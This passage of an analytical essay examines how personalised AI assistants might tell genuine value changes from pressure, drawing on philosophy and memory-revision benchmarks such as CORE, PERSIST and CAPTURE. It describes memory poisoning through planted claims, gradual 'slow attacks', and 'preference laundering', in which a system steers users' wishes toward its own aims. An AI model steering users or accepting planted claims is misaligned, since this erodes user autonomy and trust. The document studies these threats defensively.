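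The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. Smit and colleagues advise a more sensitive setting when intervention imposes little burden and a less sensitive one when it imposes a lot. With one observation a day, a traditional setting gives about one false alarm a year. If an alarm only makes the assistant mention the total and ask a question, a user might accept one every month or two, though a user who sees too many questions will start to answer yes without reading them. If an alarm makes the assistant refuse, even one false alarm a year could be too many, especially if it comes on the day of a real deadline.

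## What distinguishes a real change of values from pressure

A genuine change of values and sustained pressure can trigger the same warning, so an assistant needs other evidence to tell them apart. Users whose values have changed might state the change in general terms, give a reason for it, repeat it on different days, act on it outside the conversation, and endorse it when they see how far they have moved from the profile. Each sign makes a genuine change more likely but can also appear without one.

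### How much people vary when nobody presses them

People contradict themselves even without pressure. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and any past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, spread over as much as two weeks. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered so that participants wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

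On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair of patients 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less similar their models were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some people had therefore begun to change how they made decisions, as well as individual answers.

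Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow only the legitimate changes, those that come from reflection or experience, and ignore those that come from tiredness or wandering attention. But the same answers can fit either explanation. The 196 participants with the more consistent answers gradually relied on fewer features. If they grew tired and cut corners, their early answers represent them better, but if they worked out through practice what mattered to them, their later answers do. The researchers conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, can't show why a person changed, and that systems also need to learn people's reasons.

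A single request that contradicts a value profile is therefore weak evidence that the user's values have changed, especially where the decision was close. Whether to answer one client on a Saturday may be a close call, and the user might decide differently next week without any change in values. But giving up every Sunday is not a close call for someone who wrote a 9, so chance variation is a poor explanation for it. The study doesn't show how much people vary in decisions about their own weekends, since its patients were hypothetical, and two weeks is too short to observe most lasting changes in values.

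### A slow path is no proof of pressure

Incremental escalation is gradual, but people's interests also grow and fade gradually. An assistant therefore can't identify pressure from gradual change alone. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests personalised assistants using more than a million interactions with social media posts over 30 days. It traces 1,554 sustained interests. Users kept returning to 77% of them, while 8% gradually emerged, 13% faded and 1% were short bursts. A detector that treated every gradual rise or decline as manipulation would have flagged about a fifth of these interests.

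The record is limited evidence about individuals. To protect privacy, the dataset pools the histories of about ten people with similar interests and draws each artificial user from the pool, so a fading interest may reflect the mixture rather than one person's change of heart. The interests are also topics, such as a hobby, which people probably give up more easily than a priority like family. Software selected much of what the original users saw and may have encouraged some of their new interests. Slow change is common in the data, but we can't tell from them whether it was free of influence.

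### Stating the change and giving a reason

"From now on, work comes first" is better evidence of a real change than "just this Saturday", because the user claims that it holds beyond the occasion. But people also generalise under strain, and the user may have written it at eleven on a Sunday night, short of sleep, after the manager's third message. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they judge risks, and that scarcity makes them favour immediate relief. People also tend to prefer the patient option while it is far off and the immediate one as the moment approaches. On Tuesday a user may want to keep Sunday free, then on Sunday want to finish the report, and on Monday regret it. A general statement reflects whichever of these preferences was strongest when the user typed it, so it is stronger evidence if the user wrote it at a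 calm moment.

A user's values can also genuinely change without the user announcing it. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) imagines a gifted geneticist and pianist who pursues a cure for cancer without consciously weighing it against a career in music. She could have explained her choice if asked, so Colburn counts it as a decision she made for herself. A user may come to put work first in the same way and never think to tell the assistant.

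A reason gives the assistant more information to judge by, but the reason may rest on a mistake. If the manager has wrongly said that the company will close unless everyone works Sundays, the user's new priority may last only as long as the user believes this. Kanwal and Tran report that in their earlier research, some students' preferences about education rested on inaccurate theories and changed when the researchers corrected those theories.

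A life event can be real but have only a temporary effect. A user who puts work first "because of the audit" may want the old order back once the audit is over. Assistants handle this poorly. When Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 questions after a short-term interest had expired, it still relied on that interest in 26% of cases with one kind of memory and 51% with another. Other events change people for good, and an assistant may see little of those events. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's account of transformative experiences to warn that an assistant that anchors users to their present values may keep them from experiences that would help them grow. A vague reason is poor evidence that a change isn't real, because someone who has just become a parent, for example, may be unable to explain what is different.

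The hardest counterexample is a reason the user sincerely believes but came up with after the fact. In *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016), a chapter first published in 1983, the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* when it has adjusted in this way to what is available. If satisfying preferences were all that mattered, keeping the grapes from the fox wouldn't harm him, since he no longer wants them. Elster objects that the fox thinks them sour only because he expects to go without, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him. In the weekend example, the family might stop sending invitations after several refusals, and the user might then say, "I never really enjoyed those lunches."

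Elster contrasts this kind of adjustment with *character planning*, in which people know that their options have narrowed and deliberately learn to want what they can have. For example, a user whose family has moved abroad may decide to build Sundays around work and know exactly why. Colburn thinks Elster never clearly separates the two, and proposes a test. An influence is *covert* if it can explain a preference only as long as the person is unaware of it. The fox can't think "I call the grapes sour because I can't reach them" and still sincerely believe they are sour, but a character planner can give the full explanation and keep the preference.

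An assistant could apply the test by asking whether the user would still choose work over lunch if the invitations started again. The answer may be unreliable, since the fox in the fable would probably also say he doesn't care for grapes. A real invitation would be more informative, because choosing work would mean turning down a lunch the user could have.

### Repeating the request

A user who asks again on another day is less likely to be acting on a passing mood. An invented example shows how much this should count. Suppose the odds that the user's values have genuinely changed are 1 to 4 before any evidence comes in, which is a probability of 20%. Suppose also that a user who has changed asks for weekend work on 60% of ordinary Saturdays, and one who hasn't asks on 20%. Each such request is then three times likelier under genuine change. The assistant can update the odds by multiplying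 them by this *likelihood ratio*:

new odds = old odds × P(request | genuine change) / P(request | no genuine change)

Two requests on separate Saturdays give 1/4 × 3 × 3 = 9/4, or a probability of 9/13, about 69%.

Now suppose the user sends six requests in one evening, in the same mood and before the same deadline. Together they count as a single weak sign, with a ratio of 1.2.

| Evidence | Odds of genuine change | Probability |
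|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One request on an ordinary Saturday | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Requests on two ordinary Saturdays | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| The same two requests, then an ordinary Saturday without one | 4.5 to 4 | 53% |
| Six requests in one evening under one mood | 1.2 to 4 | 23% |
| The same six requests, wrongly treated as independent | 729 to 4 | 99% |

The last row is wrong because a ratio of 3 applies only if each request tells the assistant something that the earlier ones did not. For two requests *r*₁ and *r*₂, with *G* for genuine change and *N* for no genuine change, the correct ratio is

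P(*r*₁ | *G*) / P(*r*₁ | *N*) × P(*r*₂ | *r*₁, *G*) / P(*r*₂ | *r*₁, *N*)

The second fraction compares how likely the second request is, given the first, if the user's values have changed and if they haven't. On the evening before a deadline, someone who has just asked the assistant to clear Saturday will probably ask it to clear Sunday too, whatever their values. If the chance is 90% either way, the fraction is 1. Because the first request already showed the effect of the deadline, a second request caused by the same deadline adds no evidence that the user's values have changed.

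Spreading the requests over several days doesn't solve the problem if the same pressure comes back each time. A manager who writes every Saturday can cause ten requests in ten weeks that are hardly more independent than ten in one evening. The occasions need to differ in whatever might be pressuring the user. The assistant could learn more from a single request made while the manager is on holiday and no deadline is near than from all ten. Requests that come only on days when the manager writes are more likely under pressure than under a real change of values, so their likelihood ratio for a real change is below 1.

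Occasions without a request are also evidence. On the assumptions above, a user who has changed makes no request on 40% of ordinary Saturdays, while a user who hasn't makes none on 80%, so each ordinary Saturday without a request halves the odds that the user has changed. Software that records only the requests would overestimate the chance of a change.

The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. With starting odds of 1 to 9, the same two requests raise the probability to only 50%, while with even odds they raise it to 90%. Nobody has measured how often a user who departs from a profile has genuinely changed, so any real system would have to guess the starting odds.

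*PersonaMem-v3* uses a simpler count, giving one point to an explicit action such as a like and half a point to an implicit one such as watching to the end. A long-term interest needs at least 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, and an isolated contradiction counts as noise. This high threshold protects against accidental actions, but not against many actions with the same cause. For example, the method treats skipping many similar posts within a short time as a possible sign of real dislike, although the user could have skipped them all because they were tired that evening.

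### Acting on it elsewhere

If the user has also given up a Sunday choir and told friends that weekends are for work, the change reaches beyond the conversation, and the assistant's replies are less likely to have caused it. But a person can act on a desire in every part of their life without wanting to have it. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the desires that move a person and *second-order volitions*, which concern the desires they want to be moved by. An unwilling addict takes the drug because they can't resist a craving they don't want to act on. Similarly, someone who works compulsively may consistently put work first in their calendar, emails and friendships, and still wish they could stop.

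Consistency can also come from earlier commitments. Kanwal and Tran cite research on sunk costs, which finds that people who have invested in a failing course of action tend to continue with it even when stopping would be better. A user who has paid a year's rent on an office may keep working there on Sundays mainly to avoid wasting the money.

A user's actions may also change while the value stays the same. Kanwal and Tran separate momentary wants, goals that serve as means, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and values. In their example, a person earns money to support a family, but the work begins to undermine family life. A user who works Sundays to pay for a child's medical treatment still puts family first. An assistant that replaced the 9 with a 1 would record a change of values when the user had only given up family time to act on the old one.

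### Endorsing the whole path

Agreeing to each step isn't the same as agreeing to the result, so a user's agreement means more if they see the whole path from 9 to 1 and say, "Yes, this is how I want to live." The unwilling addict couldn't say that about his addiction. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, building on Frankfurt's idea, argues that people are autonomous when they can examine their desires critically and accept or change them in light of their higher-order preferences.

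Yet pressure can shape higher-order preferences too. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's case of a woman who has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. On Dworkin's account, the wish to be obedient should prevail. Friedman finds it more plausible that the reluctance to wash up is the woman's own and that she should revise the wish. Similarly, a user whose employer has spent years praising people who never stop working may sincerely endorse working Sundays and feel ashamed of missing their family. Missing their family may then be a better guide to what they value than their endorsement of the work.

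A lack of complaints proves even less than an explicit yes. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI that personalised its replies using a person's context changed people's decisions but hardly changed their ratings of the AI, though they reported feeling more influenced by it. A user's satisfaction with an assistant may therefore reveal little about whether it has influenced them, and asking directly about influence might reveal more.

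Colburn's solution is to require independence as well as endorsement, and covert influence destroys independence. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream advertising during a film. The audience comes out wanting ice cream and believes the taste is the reason. A viewer who learns about the frames may find other reasons to want ice cream or may reject the craving, but the frames can no longer be the whole explanation.

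This suggests that a user would need to see what led to each change before endorsing a path. A row of numbers from 9 down to 1 shows only how far the value moved, so the record should also include what came before each request, such as the manager's message, the late night or the assistant's own suggestion. An endorsement made with this information is considerably stronger, because the user has had a chance to reject the influence, but it doesn't prove that the user's values really changed. Colburn presents the absence of covert influence only as a necessary condition for independence, and the woman in Friedman's example might know exactly how her upbringing shaped her and still endorse her obedience.

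It also matters which self endorses the change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view that a rational choice should weigh the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. On that view, the 9 would keep some weight even after the user endorsed the 1, though the choice of weights would also need to be justified.

### When the assistant is part of the cause

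All five signs could appear even if conversations with the assistant had helped produce the change. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether talking to an AI about personal matters makes people want to do it again. Participants first said whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for the next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared whether people had originally preferred an AI or a human.

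A choice made right after a conversation may not last, so the researchers also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the month, the 981 people in the final sample said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could choose both.

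| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Participant's choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The study had no group that went without ChatGPT, so the overall rise in willingness to choose an AI could partly reflect other events that month. The comparison between topics is stronger because topics were assigned at random. This willingness rose more among people who discussed personal matters, or whatever they liked, than among those who kept to non-personal topics. Only the personal group had a reliably larger decline in choosing a human than the non-personal group. More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled are missing from the analysis, mostly because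 they skipped tasks or surveys, and those who stayed may have liked the conversations more. The study also measured what people said they would choose, not whom they turned to.

Participants whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to prefer an AI at the end, even after controlling for their original preference. This correlation doesn't show that validation changed their preference, because people who were already warming to the AI may have confided in it more and so received more validation.

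People might accept the shift on reflection if it came from learning something. In the shorter experiments, they came away believing that an AI was more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, which may be why their preference changed. But *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shapes users' wishes towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them. An assistant that praised every productive Saturday could have a similar effect on the weekend user without anyone intending it, and then treat the next request as evidence of what the user wants.

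Colburn's test can help here too. Someone who has come to prefer the assistant to their friends could learn that a month of personal conversations, unlike a month of non-personal ones, tends to have this effect. They might say they are glad to have discovered that the assistant listens well, or they might realise that they never decided to confide in their friends less.

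## How a system can decide whether to revise a profile

Software that stores a user's profile can mistake pressure or a passing mood for a change of mind and overwrite values the user still holds. It can also make the opposite mistake and keep acting on values the user has given up.

### From a message to a revised belief

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called CORE, which separates what a message suggests from what the software should store. It divides a profile into separate preferences, such as diet, privacy and risk tolerance, and keeps a probability *b*(*v*) for each possible value *v* of each preference, including "unknown". For the weekend user, it might hold 90% for "family first" and 10% for "work first". After every message it goes through the same steps for each preference:

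1. Give each value a score Δ(*v*) for how strongly the message supports it, and give another score to the possibility that the message contains no evidence on the matter.
2. Turn the scores into probabilities and compute three measures from them. *Relevance*, *r*, is 1 minus the probability of no evidence. *Ambiguity*, *a*, is 0 if the evidence points to a single value and 1 if it is spread evenly over all of them. *Conflict*, *q*, is the relevance multiplied by the distance between the evidence and the stored belief.
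3. Choose whether to *commit* the evidence to the profile, *defer* it as relevant but unresolved, or *ignore* it.
4. Set a gate *g* between 0 and 1, which controls the strength of the update.
5. Update the stored belief.

The model then decides whether to answer the user or ask a question first. The gate is

*g* = *c* · σ(*w*₁*r* + *w*₂(1 − *a*) + *w*₃(1 − *q*) + *w*₄*s* + *w*₀)

where *c* is 1 for commit and 0 otherwise, *s* is the confidence of the stored belief, and training sets the weights *w*. The new belief is

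new *b*(*v*) = old *b*(*v*) · exp(*g* Δ(*v*)) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the user writes "From now on, work comes first", and the scores are 1.5 for work and −1.5 for family. If the software commits with a gate of 0.8, the belief in "work first" rises from 10% to 55%. If it defers or ignores the message, *g* is 0 and the belief stays at 10%.

To train the choice in step 3, Zhang and colleagues labelled examples by a fixed rule. The system should ignore evidence that is irrelevant or explicitly temporary. It should defer evidence of a possibly lasting preference if that evidence is ambiguous or in unresolved conflict with an established preference. It should commit everything else.

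By that rule, when deciding whether to revise the profile, the software should ignore the first five weekend requests, because each concerns a single occasion. It should defer the sixth, for every Saturday morning, because that request conflicts with the profile and could express a lasting preference. It should probably defer the last two as well. The stored priority would then still be 9 when the user asks for the Sundays, so the assistant could mention it and use it as the reference point for a total check. The calendar wouldn't stay free, however, because an assistant can carry out a request without changing the profile.

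Deferring can lose evidence, because CORE doesn't keep a lasting list of what it has deferred. If a related message comes later, the software reassesses the matter from whatever part of the conversation it can still see. If someone's values really are changing but they show it only in hints spread over months, CORE could defer and then lose every hint. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious policy may delay adaptation when people express a change weakly. A running total such as CUSUM would at least record that the hints were accumulating.

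### Why updating on every turn erodes a correct belief

Suppose the software has no step 3 and lets every message change the profile. To see what happens, take the logarithm of the odds between the true value and a false one:

*M* = ln( *b*(family) / *b*(work) )

Dividing the update for one value by the update for the other cancels *Z*, which leaves

*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ*X*ₜ

where *X*ₜ is the score for family minus the score for work at turn *t*. After *T* turns,

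*M*_T = *M*₀ + *g*₁*X*₁ + … + *g*_T*X*_T

A belief of 90% has log-odds of ln 9, or about 2.2. If the gate *g* is always 1 and the messages favour work by 0.2 on average, the log-odds fall by 0.2 per turn and the belief drops below 50% at turn 11. If the gate is 0.1, the log-odds fall by 0.02 per turn and the belief drops below 50% at about turn 110.

| Turn | Belief in "family first", gate 1 | Belief in "family first", gate 0.1 |
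|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 77% | 89% |
| 11 | just under 50% | 88% |
| 22 | 10% | 85% |
| 110 | almost 0% | just under 50% |

A small gate delays the reversal but doesn't prevent it, because small steps still add up. It also slows down genuine changes. At a gate of 0.8, saying "From now on, work comes first" once would change the leading value, but at 0.1 the user would have to say it eight times. The formula for σ never gives exactly 0, so in CORE only the decision not to commit can stop the erosion completely.

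The derivation assumes that the user's real preference stays the same and that only one false value competes with it. It also describes an average, so an actual belief would fluctuate along the way. Most importantly, the 0.2 has to be the average over all turns, including those that support the true value. Zhang and colleagues write the expected loss per turn as ργ, where ρ is the share of turns that favour the false value and γ is the average amount by which they do. If 40% of turns favour work by 0.5, the expected loss is 0.2 per turn. But if the other 60% favour family by a third of a point on average, they cancel that loss. The inequality therefore holds only if the remaining turns don't favour the true value on balance. A user who often mentions the children in passing may protect the profile without knowing it.

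The method has another weakness in handling slow change, because it measures conflict against the belief after the last update, not against the profile the user first wrote. If a few wrong commits move the belief from 90% to 60%, the next message in favour of work conflicts with it less and may be easier to commit. The step check has the same weakness, and the remedy for both is to keep the original profile.

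*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes *EvoMem*, a memory system that keeps such a history. Whenever the stored memory changes, EvoMem records the old text, the new text, the reason for the change and the evidence behind it. An agent normally consults the latest version but can look up earlier ones. In the paper's tests, in which software, workflows and preferences change, EvoMem raised performance by only 1.5% on average. Those tests reward correct answers, so they don't measure how useful the history would be to a user who wants to know how a 9 became a 5.

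### What happens under pressure

To test CORE, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called PERSIST. Each conversation has about 13 turns in three phases. In the *anchoring* phase, the user establishes preferences. In the *fluctuation* phase, the user gives partial or temporary hints of different preferences. In the *confrontation* phase, which takes up about half the conversation, the model faces one of the six kinds of social pressure, such as urgency or an appeal to authority. The test set contains 1,200 conversations with 150 invented people, split about evenly among the six kinds of pressure.

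The researchers compared CORE with other methods on the same small model, Llama-3.2-3B. The best of the others was RLPA, which trains a model to maintain a profile of the user. CORE resisted unsupported pressure in 76.4% of cases, compared with 66.1% for RLPA, but still gave way in almost a quarter. When a judge model checked whether replies still respected the established preference, CORE passed 80.8% of the time and RLPA 71.9%. CORE's advantage held for all six kinds of pressure.

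The most direct measure of the first mistake is how often the software commits evidence that it should have deferred or ignored. CORE did so 11.6% of the time after the anchoring phase. In a separate test, where the pressure came before the user had established any preference, CORE's rate was 20.9% and RLPA's was 31.6%. Conflict is a weak signal when the software has no earlier preferences to compare with new evidence. A user who writes a profile in advance supplies those preferences, but one who lets the software learn their values and starts using it in the middle of a busy season does not.

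Suppose, based on these error rates, that all the evidence is misleading, that the software commits 11.6% of it at full strength, and that each mistake lowers the belief by 0.2, the average. The belief then falls by about 0.023 per turn and reverses at about turn 95, slightly sooner than with a constant gate of 0.1. Gates below 1 would delay the reversal, and restatements of the true preference could prevent it. But compared with a small constant gate, a commit decision may help mainly by letting the software accept a real change quickly, rather than by delaying a reversal.

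Zhang and colleagues tested that as well. When a user explicitly announced a lasting change, CORE accepted it at once. The new value became the most probable, at 58%, and its probability rose to 82% after two more turns. When the user first mentioned a change tentatively, CORE waited and accepted it after the user confirmed it on the next turn. CORE did not change the profile when the user made an exception for a single task. The researchers report one sequence of turns for each kind of change and no error rate. On ALOE, a benchmark where users reveal their preferences gradually, CORE held the right value after 71.7% of the turns that contained reliable evidence, compared with 68.8% for RLPA.

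The choice in step 3 seems to matter. When the researchers removed it, the rate of unsupported commits rose from about 11% to 22.9%. Another version learned to name the right action, but its choice had no effect on a stored belief. That version made unsupported commits 19.2% of the time, so most of the benefit depends on letting the choice control the update.

### Clinging to a preference the user has outgrown

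Whereas PERSIST mainly rewards models for keeping to existing preferences, *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they notice that a preference has changed. It simulates 360 users, each with about six months of conversations. From time to time a life event changes several of a user's preferences, and a conversation mentions the event without stating the new preferences. In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup wants to be comforted with stories. After several events, including a fire at the restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. When she later asks for a boost of confidence before a radio debate, the model has to choose among five replies, including one that tells a story and one that sets out three steps.

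The benchmark has 4,245 such questions, and 59% of them are about preferences that have changed. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated value 29.2% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong answers.

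That effect is smaller than it looks from the low scores, because the models did almost as badly on unchanged preferences (27.9% accuracy on average) as on changed ones (25.1%). The excess of outdated answers also comes largely from the conversations written by OpenAI's o3, one of three models used to write the benchmark's conversations. The outdated value made up 38.2% of wrong answers in that set, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% in the other two. The small drop in accuracy on changed preferences appears in all three sets.

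Another test, with 200 questions about changed preferences, is more informative because it varied the information available to the models. It used two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six months | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
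| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing thousands of irrelevant messages didn't help, so the models weren't simply losing the evidence in a long history. One explicit sentence from the user helped a great deal. The models' notes gave the worst results, even though the models had instructions to record any changed preference and the reason for it. It helps for users to say when their values have shifted, since an assistant may not infer this from news of a new job or a new baby.

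It's less clear that an assistant should infer the new preference without asking. On a sample of 60 questions, at least two of three human annotators picked the intended new preference 86.7% of the time, so people could usually infer it from the events. But Li and colleagues treat a silent inference as correct and give the model no chance to ask. If the restaurant owner had written "comfort me with stories" in her settings, an assistant following OpenAI's rule on inferred preferences would have to keep telling stories or ask whether she still wanted them.

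In real life, too, an event is an unreliable sign that someone's preferences have changed. To make their simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks, participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events in the main analysis, two to five of the ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The figure was 69.6% with a threshold of one point and 6.6% with a threshold of four.

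Software that assumed a large change after every such event would therefore usually be wrong. The 17.5% is also the best available starting probability for genuine change, but it is rough. Some of the movement may be ordinary variation in how people fill in a scale. Cancelled events could have shown how much, but the main estimate leaves them out. The participants were mostly under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Two weeks is also too short to show whether a change lasts.

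### Acting, asking and updating

In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) studied what people want an assistant to do when a user's preference is established, has become uncertain, or has been revised by newer evidence. They showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages covering these cases and asked them to choose between replies that followed different strategies.

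| Strategy | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the old preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Switch to the new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Even when newer evidence had replaced the old preference, only about a quarter of the choices were for switching straight away. Most were for checking first in some way, which supports the deferral and clarification steps in CORE.

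When eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote their own replies, they used a strategy people found acceptable 83.1% of the time when the preference was established, but only 36.9% when it was uncertain and 47.9% when it was revised. They usually kept acting on the old preference. Yet when Dey and colleagues gave them four replies to choose from, the models picked an acceptable one more than 80% of the time in every situation. When the researchers told them which strategy to use, the models used it on 95% of turns.

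The models could recognise a suitable strategy and follow one, but they rarely chose one on their own. Explaining the strategies in the prompt didn't reliably fix this. Guessing would have produced an acceptable choice half the time, which makes the multiple-choice score less impressive, but the difference from free writing is still large. This difference suggests that a separate step for choosing what to do with the evidence, as in CORE, may work better than having the model choose while it writes a reply.

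### The trade-off between the two mistakes

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) comes closest to testing both mistakes together. It covers cases where an assistant finds a statement in its conversation or documents that contradicts what it has stored about the user. The user may have changed, or someone else may have planted the statement in a web page or shared file. The 480 test episodes include real changes, some sudden and some gradual, planted claims, and harmless noise such as sarcasm and typing errors.

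Their system, also called CAPTURE, has more options than CORE. It can keep the old belief, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace it, ask the user, or quarantine the claim. A quarantined claim can't influence replies, and the system drops it after about two weeks unless further evidence supports it. The system can replace a stable value only after the user makes two confident statements in separate sessions, or three in one session.

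| Method | Real changes followed | Planted claims that altered a reply | Noise saved as a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the most recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% | 41.2% |
| Replace whatever a new statement contradicts | 81.5% | 34.8% | 24.1% |
| Accept only what arrives in the user's own messages | 74.1% | 20.0% | 19.6% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 8.9% |

In the first three rows, the methods that follow real changes more readily also accept more planted claims. CAPTURE does well on both measures, but much of the gain comes from its training labels. A simpler model trained on the same labels followed 82.1% of real changes and accepted 15.9% of planted claims. When attackers tailored their claims to CAPTURE, their success rate rose to 24.7%, so CAPTURE did no better than the filter that accepts only the user's own messages (22.1%).

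Hossain and colleagues also prove a limit on simple rules. Take any rule that looks only at how long ago the stored belief was last confirmed and at the channel through which the new claim arrived. Then

wrongly accepted + wrongly rejected ≥ 1 − *D*

where the two terms are the share of false claims the rule accepts and the share of genuine changes it rejects. *D* measures how differently false and genuine claims are distributed over those two features, from 0 for no difference to 1 for complete separation. In a matched set of 480 pairs, *D* was about 0.34. The filter accepted 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine changes, which together come to the bound of about 66%.

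The weekend user is a harder case because they type the request themselves, whether they have changed their values or are giving in to a manager. The channel therefore can't distinguish the two. If the timing is also the same, *D* is 0, and a rule that accepts only 30% of the requests made under pressure must reject at least 70% of the genuine ones. Better results require more information, such as the history of the conversation. A classifier given the whole history distinguished planted claims from genuine changes with about 84% accuracy, but nobody has shown that it could also distinguish requests made under pressure from genuine ones.

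Asking the user is the other way to get more information. According to the proof, asking pays when

cost of asking + chance of a wrong answer < chance of a mistake without asking

with the cost expressed as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. If a question costs a tenth as much as a mistake and users answer wrongly 8% of the time, the assistant should ask whenever its best guess has more than an 18% chance of being wrong. In the earlier invented example, requests on two ordinary Saturdays raised the probability of genuine change to 69%. Treating the change as real would then be a mistake 31% of the time, so the assistant should ask.

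However, the proof assumes that an attacker can't influence the user's answer. That is reasonable for a claim hidden in a web page, because the user can deny it. But a manager can pressure the user directly, and a user who makes a request under pressure at eleven at night will probably confirm it a minute later. If pressure made the answers wrong 45% of the time, the threshold for asking would rise to a 55% chance that the assistant's own guess is wrong. The better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time, so asking would never be worthwhile. The assistant would do better to carry out only what is urgent and ask about the profile on a calmer day.

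CAPTURE's requirement of two separate sessions has a similar purpose, since it makes a lasting change depend on more than one occasion. CAPTURE also accepts three statements in one session, which gives much less protection against a single bad evening. The weekend requests could meet even the two-session requirement, because they come over several weeks.

### Small steps from the user remain untested

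None of these systems has been tested on a case like the weekend user's. In PERSIST, the pressure follows an established preference but doesn't build through a series of small requests, each going slightly beyond the last. The benchmark also can't establish when a real person has changed, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because its creators decide in advance which changes count as genuine. The people in HorizonBench's conversations do change, but nobody pressures them to.

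CAPTURE includes both gradual change and deliberate manipulation, but the manipulator is a third party. Its results still suggest that slow pressure would be hard to detect. About half of the planted claims that succeeded came through the user's own messages, for example in text pasted from a document. Another 21% belonged to slow attacks, in which the manipulator repeatedly asserted a small shift over many turns. Hossain and colleagues note that such attacks are by design hard to distinguish from gradual drift, and they don't claim to have solved the problem.

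A literature search found no study that gives an assistant a user's own written profile, tests it with a series of gradually escalating requests, and compares users under pressure with users whose values have really changed. Such a study may exist, but research on jailbreaks, goal drift and personal memory has so far covered these elements separately.

If both groups in the comparison sent the same messages at the same times, no system could treat them differently, and the test would measure only how readily each system revises a profile. The two histories would have to differ in some way that an assistant could notice, as they often would in life. One user might keep asking to work on Sundays after the deadline has passed and the manager has gone on holiday, while the other stops. Researchers could then count how often a system overwrites the second user's profile and how many weeks it takes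 to update the first user's.
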